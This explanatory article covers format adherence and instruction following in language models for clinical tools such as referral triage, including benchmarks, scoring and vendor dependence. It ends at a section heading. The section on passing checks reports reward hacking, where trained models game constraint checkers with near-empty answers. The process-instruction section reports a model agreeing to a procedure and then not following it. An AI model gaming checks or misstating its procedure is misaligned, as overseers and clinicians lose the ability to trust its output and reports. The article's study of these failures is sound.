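# Format Adherence and Instruction Following in Proprietary and Open-Weight Language Models, and the Risks of Depending on One Vendor for Clinical Tools

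## What are format adherence and instruction following, and why do clinical tools need them?

A language model is a program that generates text, one short piece (a token) at a time, in reply to text it receives, called the prompt. For these models, instruction following means doing the task a prompt sets while obeying every explicit requirement in it. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in much the same way and includes performing the task, so a perfectly formed but empty record would not count. Format adherence is the part of instruction following that concerns the form of the output, such as fixed headings, a word limit or valid JSON (a plain-text notation for labelled data that other programs can read). A content constraint is a requirement about what the output must or must not say, such as "do not name a diagnosis".

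A clinical tool usually passes the model's output to another program, which can't skip over a stray sentence the way a person chatting with the model can. *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about business software generally: a format violation breaks the later steps even when the answer inside it is right.

Referral triage is a typical clinical use. In most health systems, a specialist clinic sees patients only after a GP or another doctor has written a referral letter. Someone at the clinic reads each letter and decides how soon the patient should come. Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, describe this reading as slow, laborious and variable between clinicians. Foley, Hession and colleagues (2026), in *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, link it to pressure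 on waiting lists and possible harm to patients. These problems have led to interest in software that reads the letters. Of the ten systems in Lim Fung and colleagues' review, all from before March 2024, only one had been put into use in a hospital's workflow.

### One letter and four outputs

Suppose a GP writes to a rheumatology clinic about a 58-year-old woman. She has had six weeks of pain and swelling in both hands, her morning stiffness lasts more than an hour, and a blood marker of inflammation is raised. She also has hypertension. The GP does not suggest a diagnosis for her joint symptoms.

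The clinic's tool sends this letter to a model with a prompt that asks for JSON and nothing else. The JSON must have five fields: age, specialty, urgency, diagnoses and summary. Urgency must be "routine", "urgent" or "emergency". The summary may run to 60 words at most, and the output may contain no diagnosis that is not in the letter. A correct output looks like this:

```
{
  "age": 58,
  "specialty": "rheumatology",
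  "urgency": "urgent",
  "diagnoses": ["hypertension"],
  "summary": "Six weeks of painful, swollen hands. Morning stiffness over an hour. Raised inflammatory marker."
}
```

Another model might return the same record with a polite opening:

```
Here is the structured summary of the referral:
{
  "age": 58,
  "specialty": "rheumatology",
  "urgency": "urgent",
  "diagnoses": ["hypertension"],
  "summary": "Six weeks of painful, swollen hands. Morning stiffness over an hour. Raised inflammatory marker."
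}
```

Here the JSON is valid, but the urgency value is not on the list:

```
{
  "age": 58,
  "specialty": "rheumatology",
  "urgency": "soon",
  "diagnoses": ["hypertension"],
  "summary": "Six weeks of painful, swollen hands. Morning stiffness over an hour. Raised inflammatory marker."
}
```

And here the form is faultless, but the model has added a diagnosis of its own:

```
{
  "age": 58,
  "specialty": "rheumatology",
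  "urgency": "urgent",
  "diagnoses": ["hypertension", "rheumatoid arthritis"],
  "summary": "Six weeks of painful, swollen hands. Morning stiffness over an hour. Raised inflammatory marker."
}
```

The polite opening causes an error in the parser, the software that turns JSON text into data, because the text starts with the word "Here" instead of an opening brace. The parser stops and the clinic loses time, but nothing false enters a record. The invented diagnosis causes no error, because every field is present and of the right type, so the program adds "rheumatoid arthritis" to the patient's file. The GP never wrote that diagnosis, though it might turn out to be true, and the next doctor may take it for an established finding.

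If the developer has written a schema (a formal description of the fields, types and permitted values) and checks each output against it, the program stops when it finds "soon". If the tool only parses the JSON, "soon" enters the database without an error, and the letter may end up in none of the clinic's three queues.

The urgency list and the word limit are verifiable constraints, which a short program can check. The rule about diagnoses is generally a judged constraint, which means a person or another language model has to compare the output with the letter. Quiet failures therefore tend to involve judged constraints.

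For *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) put a schema in the prompt of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 and checked 3,997 outputs against it, none of them clinical. Of the 1,126 outputs that failed, 681 did so because of a code fence, the lines of backticks that chat websites use to display code. Another 263 failed because a field was too long, 9 because of a chatty opening, and 8 because a value wasn't on the allowed list. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, so the totals are a poor guide to models in general. When Verma removed the code fences, only 48% of those outputs passed. Nearly all the rest had a field over its length limit, which had not appeared in the parser's error message.

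Outputs can also stop too early. In *templar* (2026), a project on radiology report templates, 115 of 409 outputs from locally run models failed strict parsing, mostly because the JSON was cut off. When a failure is obvious, developers often ask the model again. *Dental-TriageBench* (2026), for example, gave each model up to three attempts to return a complete, readable record.

Retrying doesn't fix a quiet failure, because no error triggers the retry. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), models that followed the schema more than 97% of the time still got 17 to 31% of the values wrong. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of agents that take customers' orders, reports an extreme case. With software enforcing the schema, the small model Gemma-2-2B returned valid records every time but got only 2% of the orders right.

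### Form, content and clinical accuracy

Prompts for clinical tools tend to mix rules about form with rules about content. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) uses a system prompt for turning a clinical record into JSON that forbids markdown, comments, and findings the source text does not support, all in the same short list. The prompt also requires an empty value wherever information is missing.

A model can obey all of this and still be clinically wrong. If it marks the woman with swollen hands as "routine", it has picked a permitted value and invented nothing, but she may wait months for an assessment she needs soon. An output can also meet any one of the three requirements (correct format, permitted content and sound clinical judgment) without meeting the other two. A paragraph of prose that calls her case urgent and suggests rheumatoid arthritis might satisfy a rheumatologist, but it breaks both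 the format and the content constraint. A prose note that books her as routine and adds no diagnosis meets only the content constraint, and valid JSON containing both "routine" and "rheumatoid arthritis" meets only the format constraint.

*Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) describes an actual test much like the example. A rheumatologist constructed 20 GP referrals, and 23 models sorted each into one of five urgency categories, three times with a simple prompt and three times with a detailed one. All 2,760 outputs gave a category that the software could read. The format was easy to follow, and following it did not indicate accuracy, which varied widely between models under the simple prompt. The best models agreed with a panel of four rheumatologists on 18 of 20 cases. Even with the detailed prompt, some models placed patients in a less urgent category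 than the panel did. The panel was also an imperfect standard, since its four members had chosen the same category in only half the cases before conferring.

Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, also had trouble with output format. They asked small models to turn five fictional doctors' notes into JSON with diagnostic billing codes. At first, code fences and extra text spoiled many of the outputs. Enforcing the format in software (a later section explains how) removed the malformed JSON, but one model then returned nothing. Correct codes remained hard to get. In the baseline test, 3 of 25 outputs had them, and one model put single letters in the code field for a patient with a facial injury and kidney damage.

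### How a model comes to follow instructions

A newly trained language model only continues text. Given a referral letter and a list of rules, it may well add more rules instead of following them. Developers turn it into a chat model through further training, and Goldstein and colleagues sketch the history of these methods. Early on, developers trained models on example instructions with good answers, or used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's preferences between answers into a reward and makes highly rewarded answers more likely. More recently, developers have used programs to assign some of the reward.

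Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, train models to follow instructions whose results a program can check. They attach one or more verifiable constraints, such as a maximum number of sentences, to an ordinary instruction, and the model generates 16 answers. A short program checks each answer against each constraint, the results add up to a reward, and training shifts the model towards the answers that scored well. This raised the score of Tülu 3, a small open model, from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval, a widely used test with 25 types of checkable constraint. On a harder test, with constraints absent from its training, its score rose from 28.9 to about 45.

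This training can make the rest of a response worse. When asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, many models write a decent recipe but repeat words, while models with this training tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. In a clinic, the equivalent would be a summary that meets its 60-word limit by leaving out an allergy. Rewards can also cover constraints that require judgment. In *VerIF* (2025), code checks requirements such as length, a language model checks requirements such as style, and the training reward combines the two.

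Every vendor chooses its own training examples, raters, checking programs and idea of good behaviour, so models from different vendors behave differently. OpenAI, for instance, publishes a Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and its *Model Release Notes* record a revision on 18 August 2026. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B Instruct always complied when asked to put an answer in a common mathematical notation with curly braces. When the prompt asked for square brackets instead, GPT-4.1 complied 53% of the time and Qwen3 73%. They suspect that the models had memorised the familiar format in training, which fits the numbers but is hard to prove from outside the companies that trained them.

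Formatting errors can also change between releases from a single vendor. Verma found no code fences in 502 outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they accounted for 61% of the failures of its successor, Sonnet 5. GPT-4o typically failed by returning the schema itself instead of a completed record, which none of the GPT-5.6 models did. Goldstein and colleagues found that models with similar overall scores failed at different kinds of constraint, so averages can hide such differences.

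### Models, versions and settings

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. The owner of a proprietary model does not release its weights, so others can use the model only through services the owner permits. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, run on Anthropic's own service and on the clouds of Amazon and Google. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run under a licence. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are examples from 2026. Hartnett and colleagues ran open-weight models on a laptop so that no clinical notes had to leave the device.

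A model version is one fixed release, usually with a dated name such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. An alias is a name that the vendor can point at a newer version without the user changing anything. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new models for the alias "chat-latest" on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. Aliases and fixed versions can have similar names. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version. Anthropic adds that changes to the software around a fixed version, such as its safety filters, occasionally alter its behaviour slightly. A fixed version also has a retirement date, after which the vendor no longer answers requests to it.

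A few settings also affect how well a model follows instructions. One is the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and accompanies every request. In the referral tool, it would contain the rules about fields and diagnoses, and the letter would be sent separately as the user's message. OpenAI calls these instructions the developer message and trains its models to rank them above the user's.

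Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which makes outputs more repeatable. However, several newer models, including the GPT-5.6 family and Claude Sonnet 5, rejected the setting when Verma tried it, so the same letter can produce different outputs on different days. In reasoning mode, a model generates intermediate working before its answer, and the developer can often set how much. OpenAI advises that reasoning models and ordinary chat models work better with different prompts.

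### Why obedience and dependence are linked

A developer tunes a clinical prompt to one model, for example by banning code fences if the model tends to add them, or by including a worked example if it skips a field. The more closely the prompt fits that model, the less the developer can learn from test results about how the prompt will work with any other model, including the same vendor's next version.

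Prompts vary in how much they lose when moved to another model. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), system prompts optimised for one model mostly gave other models no gain or a small loss on a test of logical inference, with accuracy down 1.4% on average. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found better results, with a tuned prompt helping the receiving model in 31 of 49 pairings and hurting it in 16. Both studies measured correct answers, but a clinical tool also needs to follow instructions. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because it measured whether models still met a prompt's constraints after researchers had cut down its examples. The shortened prompts usually worked on other models, but one made for the open-weight Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five of the others.

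## How is instruction following scored?

To score a model, testers split the prompt into separate constraints and check every output against each one. For a verifiable constraint, such as the referral tool's 60-word limit, a program can count the words by splitting the text at spaces, then return 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The program gives the same result for the same text every time and costs almost nothing to run.

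The rule against new diagnoses needs a judge because a simple text comparison would give the wrong result if the letter used "RA" where the output has "rheumatoid arthritis", or if the letter mentioned the disease only because the GP had ruled it out. An LLM judge receives the letter, the output and a question such as "Does the output contain a diagnosis that the letter does not make?", and answers yes or no. Some testers ask for a grade instead. Goldstein and colleagues, for example, have their judge mark each passage from 1 to 5, and count 4 or 5 as a pass.

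### IFEval and IFBench

Most program-checked tests derive from IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Because human raters were slow and expensive, and LLM judges were only as good as the model used, IFEval includes only 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, a ban on commas, or an answer entirely in JSON. The team added one to three of these to ordinary requests, removed illogical combinations, reworded the rest and edited the results by hand to produce 541 prompts.

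Even these checks can go wrong. If a prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text make a plain comparison fail. IFEval therefore has two scores. Strict scoring checks the output as is. Loose scoring also checks versions with the asterisks, first line, or last line removed, in every combination, and counts the instruction as followed if any version passes. GPT-4 satisfied every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. Loose scoring can wrongly pass an answer that meets a word limit only after its first line is removed.

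For a clinical tool, the strict score is usually the relevant one. Loose scoring allows an extra first line, often a polite opening, and such a line stops the parser in the referral example. A developer whose software already strips these lines could reasonably use the loose score.

IFEval soon became too easy. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion weights scored above 80%. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected overfitting: models had learned IFEval's 25 types of instruction without learning to follow precise instructions in general. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of instruction, such as writing two statements for every question or putting every fifth word in French. Two leading models at the time, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

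Part of that drop came from difficulty, because the team deliberately chose challenging constraints. One of their training experiments is more direct evidence of overfitting. A model trained on the same constraint types as IFEval but with different numbers, for instance limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test, scored consistently lower than a model trained on the test's own range. If changing the numbers can lower scores, a good IFEval score is weak evidence that a model will follow an unusual clinical prompt. IFEval also no longer distinguishes between the best models, which now score near the maximum, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *COMPLEXIF*.

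### One constraint or all of them

There are two common ways to add up the checks. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of all constraints that the outputs satisfy. The task-level pass rate is the share of outputs that satisfy every constraint. Zhou and colleagues call these instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% on the first measure and 76.9% on the second under IFEval's strict scoring.

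Xu and colleagues write the task-level check as a product. Let x be the task, r the model's response and k the number of constraints. Each check v returns 1 if the response satisfies its constraint and 0 if it doesn't:

pass(x, r) = v₁(x, r) × v₂(x, r) × … × vₖ(x, r)

The task score is the product of the constraint scores, so a zero on any constraint makes the task score zero. The referral prompt has five main constraints: return only JSON, include the five fields, choose the urgency from the list, stay within the word limit and add no new diagnoses. The output with "soon" as its urgency satisfies the other four, so it scores 80% at constraint level but fails at task level.

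If a model meets each of ten constraints 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, an output has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of meeting all ten. A clinic that uses the model for 200 letters a week would get about 80 with at least one fault.

| Constraints in the prompt | All met, if each is met 95% of the time | All met, if each is met 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
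| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

A clinical tool needs the task-level figure because it uses the whole record, and nine correct fields do not make up for an invented diagnosis in the tenth. However, the task-level rate treats all faults alike, counting a code fence as much as an invented diagnosis, so a developer also needs the failures listed by constraint. Published scores may be neither of these rates. LIFT-Bench, built by Goldstein and colleagues, reports a weighted average in which following the outline counts for 10% and everything else for 90%, so a score of 0.96 does not mean that 96% of the documents were free of faults.

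The 60% figure assumes that constraints fail independently, which rarely holds exactly. With ten constraints at 95% each, the true task-level rate could be as high as 95%, if all the failures fell on the same outputs, or as low as 50%, if no two did. On the program-checked half of ComplexIF, 14 models passed an average of 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Independence would predict about 11% for two and 4% for three, so the failures must cluster. Some requests are probably easier to combine with constraints than others. Xu and colleagues may have added to the effect by keeping only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts, which removes the worst combinations.

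Constraints can also conflict. A 60-word limit makes it harder to list every current medicine, so a model that obeys one rule is more likely to break the other, and the task-level rate may fall below the product. The only reliable way to find the rate for a particular prompt is to measure it.

### How far to trust a judge

A short program cannot check tone, scope, faithfulness to a source, or most of the content constraints in a clinical prompt, so a test without judges could cover little beyond form. Using a judge requires an extra model call for each check or batch of checks, and the score then depends partly on the judge.

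Xu and colleagues measured how much scores depend on the judge, using the half of ComplexIF that is scored by a judge model. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and an open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, score the same responses, so any difference came from the judge alone. Changing the judge moved a model's task-level score by 5 to 9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, got 76.8% from Claude Opus 4.6 and 68.1% from GPT-5.5. The order of the 14 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between any two judges (1 would mean identical order).

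Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 94.5% of individual judged items, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. About 90% of items passed whichever judge scored them, so two judges would agree on roughly 85% of items by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which for this pair gives (94.5 − 85) ÷ (100 − 85), or about 0.64. The other two pairs of judges scored 0.53 and 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

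A developer can therefore use judged scores to choose between two models, provided that the same judge rated both. Judged scores are much less reliable for checking an absolute requirement, such as "at least 95% of outputs must add no diagnosis", because one judge might pass a model that another would fail.

Testing whether judges are right requires human labels, because judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 cases in which people had decided whether a long output met one specific requirement. The outputs were either research reports or records of a model working on software. The team scored 18 judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on outputs that meet the requirement and its accuracy on outputs that don't. A judge that always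 answers "yes" therefore gets 50%. The best judge reached 94.7% on the reports, and a different one reached 89.4% on the software records. The human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% when scored against the final agreed labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as people.

Judges erred either by accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement or by adding conditions that the requirement did not contain. Three of the strongest judges shared only 16% of their errors on the reports and 21% on the software records. This suggests that a second judge from another vendor would catch many of the first one's errors, though Peng and colleagues did not test mixed panels.

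They did test several cheaper adjustments:

- A stricter judging prompt raised the score of one weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 11.8 points on the software records and lowered that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger one, by 9.2.
- Putting four or five requirements into one call made little difference on the reports, but it lowered every judge's score on the software records, often by more than ten points.
- Asking the same judge three to five times and taking the majority answer helped a little. Further votes added almost nothing, since they can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

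Goldstein and colleagues compared their own judge, Gemma-4-31B, with human labels on 305 passages. It rejected only 6 of the 227 passages that people had accepted, but it accepted 45 of the 78 that people had rejected. When given the whole document and the full prompt instead of the relevant section and a simplified request, it accepted 68 of the 78. A judge this lenient would miss many invented diagnoses while giving the clinic a reassuring score.

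Even an accurate judge can overstate the violation rate when violations are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs contain an invented diagnosis, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both good and bad outputs. It would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the 980 good ones. The tester would report a violation rate of 6.8% instead of 2%, and most of the flagged outputs would be fine. Someone has to read the flagged outputs and a sample of the others before the reported rate can be relied on. None of these studies used clinical text, so a clinic would also need to check its judge against clinicians' labels.

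### Passing the checks without doing the task

Developers now train models with the same kind of checking programs that score them. This makes reward hacking possible, where a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, a program that only counts words and looks for five fields would give full marks to a referral whose summary field contained only the word "Hands."

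Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from their own training. The model had to work out how much a flower shop should cut its price to maximise profit, in an answer of at least 972 words that included certain keywords and highlighted six sections. It repeated the keywords in bold over and over and did not attempt the arithmetic.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) scored leading models on IFBench in two ways. Programs checked the constraints, and three LLM judges rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request itself. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to answer less well. For one request without constraints, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a good explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also demanded exactly five numbers, it returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which got full credit from the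 checker and 2.00 from the judges. Some loss of quality is expected because an odd constraint can rule out the best answer, but the model could have included five numbers and still given the explanation.

The team then trained five small model configurations on the checkers alone. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. A single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the ratings, so their absolute values should be read with caution, but quality fell in all five configurations.

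The proposed remedy, CALIF, uses the model as it was before this training. It measures the probability that the earlier model assigns to a new answer as a reply to the request without the constraints. An answer that passes the checks earns a bonus if this probability lies between two limits, which come from the earlier model's own answers with and without the constraints. An answer above the upper limit earns nothing, because endlessly repeated phrases are highly predictable and would otherwise be rewarded. CALIF kept quality at 4.59 but lost more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction, which reached 34.6%.

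A different approach rewards the content directly. Goldstein and colleagues trained the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. One run used IFTrain, the training constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues released with IFBench. IFTrain's checks ignore whether the response answers the question. The other run used LIFT-Train, in which the model drafts a document and most of the reward depends on whether each section contains what the prompt asked for. They tested both models on five benchmarks. Two, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, rely heavily on judged requirements and resemble neither training set. The scores are percentages after 180 training steps.

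| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each kind of training mainly improved the test that resembles it. On the two outside tests, IFTrain lowered the scores slightly and LIFT-Train raised them by less than a point, which is too little to show that LIFT-Train teaches instruction following in general.

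The responses are better evidence of reward hacking. During training on IFTrain, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times. The model answered "China" and received full marks. By the end of training, 38% of its answers had a high score and fewer than 30 words. Training on LIFT-Train produced no such answers, and the median length stayed above 380 words. The two training sets also differ in topic and layout, so Goldstein and colleagues ran a version of LIFT-Train with IFTrain's plain layout, and the answers still did not collapse in length. The topics still differed, but the content reward is the most likely explanation.

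Combining programs and LLM judges in the training reward seems to help even with constraints that a program can check. *VerIF* reports that removing the LLM judge from the reward lowered the model's IFEval score from 84.5% to 74.7%, although nothing in IFEval needs a judge.

Clinical developers rarely train models, but the same thing can happen on a smaller scale when they pick the prompt with the best checker score. Format scores are safer to use alongside a measure of the summary's quality.

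### Instructions about process

Some instructions concern how the model should work. A prompt might require it to read each document separately, or to remove patients' names from a file before analysing it. The finished text may look the same whether or not the model followed the instruction.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did, using logs of every call they made to tools for opening files. One task was to read 50 files individually when a tool for reading them in a batch was also available. Under the default wording, none of the six models followed the procedure in any of its ten sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions and then used the batch tool every time.

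The 0% result depended on the prompt and the available tools. When the prompt explicitly said not to read in batches, four of the six models complied in at least 90% of sessions, though GPT-4o never complied and Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 10%. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance to 75%. Compliance also varied by task. The models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions when asked to, but they masked personal data before analysing it in only 4%, even though no batch tool was available. The models, which also included Gemini 2.5 Flash, are all well behind those of late 2026.

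Nine people who saw only the text of the responses could not tell which sessions had followed the procedure, and by majority vote they identified none of the 15 compliant ones. The raters were not experts, but LLM judges did little better. On average, 40 to 53% of their verdicts were correct, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three options. Shin argues from information theory that no reader could recover the missing facts from the text. That is true of steps that leave no trace in the output, but some do leave one. If only the third of five letters mentions a penicillin allergy and the summary omits it, a reader has reason to suspect that the model skipped that letter.

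When the model opens each document through a tool, a log can show whether it opened them separately. If the developer pastes all five letters into one prompt, no log shows how the model read them, and the model's claim that it read each one carefully doesn't verify that it did. A developer who needs separate readings can send each letter in its own request, so that the software controls the procedure.

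## Do proprietary models follow instructions better than open-weight ones?

In tests from 2026, the best open-weight models follow instructions about as well as the best proprietary models, and sometimes better. Small models of both kinds score much lower. The belief that open-weight models are bad at following formats comes largely from tests in 2023 and 2024, which compared small open-weight models with GPT-4 and its main rivals.

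### The gap in 2024

*FoFo* (Xia, Xing et al., 2024) tested 13 models on 494 prompts, each asking for a document in a detailed format from one of ten fields, including healthcare, law and finance. GPT-4 drafted the prompts and human experts checked them. One prompt asked for a prescription for a 55-year-old with type 2 diabetes and hypertension, with the medicines in a table, the lifestyle advice in bullet points, and the laboratory tests and refills in separate sections. GPT-4 also judged the answers and failed any that missed even one requirement.

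On FoFo, the four proprietary models passed 80 to 91% of the prompts, and the nine open ones passed 23 to 64%. General chat tests showed no such gap. On AlpacaEval, which rates answers to open-ended questions, Mistral 7B Instruct scored 92.8 and GPT-3.5 scored 93.4, but on FoFo Mistral passed 47% of the prompts and GPT-3.5 passed 81%. Xia and colleagues concluded that following formats is a separate skill that the usual training of open models might not teach. An earlier test, *FollowEval* (2023), also ranked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 above the open models.

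Neither test could separate the effect of the licence from the effect of model size. The open models in FoFo had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, and in *FollowEval* the larger models of a series usually beat the smaller ones. Scores also varied widely among open models of the same size. WizardLM 13B passed 27% of FoFo's prompts in version 1.1 and 64% in version 1.2.

GPT-4 was also a lenient judge. Five people checked 100 of its verdicts on Mistral's answers and disagreed with 16, in each of which it had overlooked a fault. Xia and colleagues did not check GPT-4's verdicts on its own answers, which got the highest score.

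### Overall scores in 2026

FireBench, from March 2026, tests the kinds of instructions businesses give models. Zhang and colleagues ran 11 models on 2,470 samples in six categories. The format category requires answers in JSON, XML or less common notations. Two others require or forbid particular content. The remaining three cover asking a customer for information in a fixed order, sorting tables, and declining to answer when the model is unsure or a document lacks the answer. The table gives percentages for seven of the models.

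| Model | Weights | Overall | Format | Required content | Forbidden content | Sorting tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | open | 74.0 | 54.3 | 84.0 | 81.4 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | proprietary | 72.7 | 62.2 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | proprietary | 70.5 | 86.9 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | open | 66.3 | 65.6 | 87.0 | 93.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | proprietary | 65.3 | 64.0 | 79.0 | 74.5 | 63.0 |
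| Kimi K2 Instruct | open | 62.1 | 56.6 | 90.0 | 94.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.1, without reasoning | proprietary | 58.6 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 82.5 | 16.0 |

DeepSeek V3.1 came first overall but tenth of 11 on format. Its lead came from sorting tables and from declining to answer at the right times. Without the sorting category, GPT-4.1 would lead with an average of 78% to DeepSeek's 74%. GPT-4.1 also beat the newer GPT-5.1 by more than 20 points on format. A referral tool mainly needs correct format and permitted content, and GPT-4.1 was the best choice for both in this test. However, GPT-4.1 also graded the answers in the two content categories, including its own.

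Three of FireBench's four authors work for Fireworks AI, which sells hosting of open-weight models and so benefits when one ranks first. Programs scored most of the samples, which leaves little room for bias in individual scores. The choice of categories and their equal weighting are more open to question, because one category changes the ranking so much. DeepSeek's published category scores also average 77.3%, not 74.0%, though it leads on either figure.

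On format alone, the four proprietary models in FireBench still did better on average, scoring 69% compared with 55% for the seven open-weight models. Only one open-weight model, Qwen3 235B Instruct, scored higher than any of the proprietary ones.

All of these models date from 2025, and tests of newer ones show no such advantage. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 5,000 instructions in October 2026, all with reasoning on. Each instruction had three formatting constraints, such as a ban on bullet points, a required heading and a prescribed ending. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, met all three in 82.8% of its answers and GPT-5.6 Sol in 82.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed with 78.1%, then the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 77.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 60.1%, behind five open-weight models. Gao and colleagues used LLM judges and removed the easiest instructions,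 so pass rates in a real tool would differ.

LIFT-Bench, also from October 2026, covers the widest range of recent models. Goldstein and colleagues at AI21 Labs, an AI company, gave 17 models 784 tasks and ran each task eight times. In each task, the model writes a document on a set topic under a list of constraints. A program checks some of the constraints, and an LLM judge checks the others. The scores below run from 0 to 1. The last two columns show separate scores for tasks whose constraints each apply to one section and tasks whose constraints apply to the whole document.

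| Model | Weights | Overall | One section | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | open | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | proprietary | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | proprietary | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | proprietary | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | proprietary | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
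| GLM-5.3 | open | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | open | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | open | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | proprietary | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | proprietary | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

### One section or the whole document

Most LIFT-Bench tasks come with an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. For example, the section on a tournament's history might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The other tasks have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole text. GPT-5.5 leads on tasks with an outline, but open-weight models have the four highest scores on tasks without one. The fourth, Qwen3.8 at 0.73, is barely ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

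A model can handle constraints a few at a time when each applies to only one section, and a lapse in one section leaves the others intact. Constraints on the whole document are harder because every sentence has to satisfy all of them. For example, a single English sentence breaks a rule that the text must be in Spanish. The number of constraints does not explain the difficulty, since Goldstein and colleagues compared tasks with ten constraints or fewer and found that all the models except Qwen3.8 still did significantly worse without an outline.

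The layout of the prompt may also matter. Tasks with an outline list their constraints as bullet points under each section, while the others put them in running prose, where a model could more easily miss one. Goldstein and colleagues did not test the two differences separately, so it is unclear why Kimi K3's score drops by 0.11 between the two kinds of task and GPT-5.5's by 0.25.

GPT-5 nano, by contrast, does better without an outline. Tasks with an outline can include dozens of constraints, which small models handle poorly. On short documents, GPT-5 nano's score fell from 0.71 with the fewest constraints to 0.47 with the most, while Kimi K3's fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Each step up in the number of constraints elsewhere in the document also lowered scores on an otherwise unchanged section, by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 4.7% for the open-weight Qwen3-32B, and 0.4% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus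 4.8.

The referral prompt contains both kinds of constraint. The list of urgency values and the 60-word limit each apply to one field, while the ban on new diagnoses and the requirement to return only JSON apply to the whole output. A developer choosing a model from LIFT-Bench should therefore look at both columns, since the overall score is their average.

### More constraints, longer conversations and reasoning

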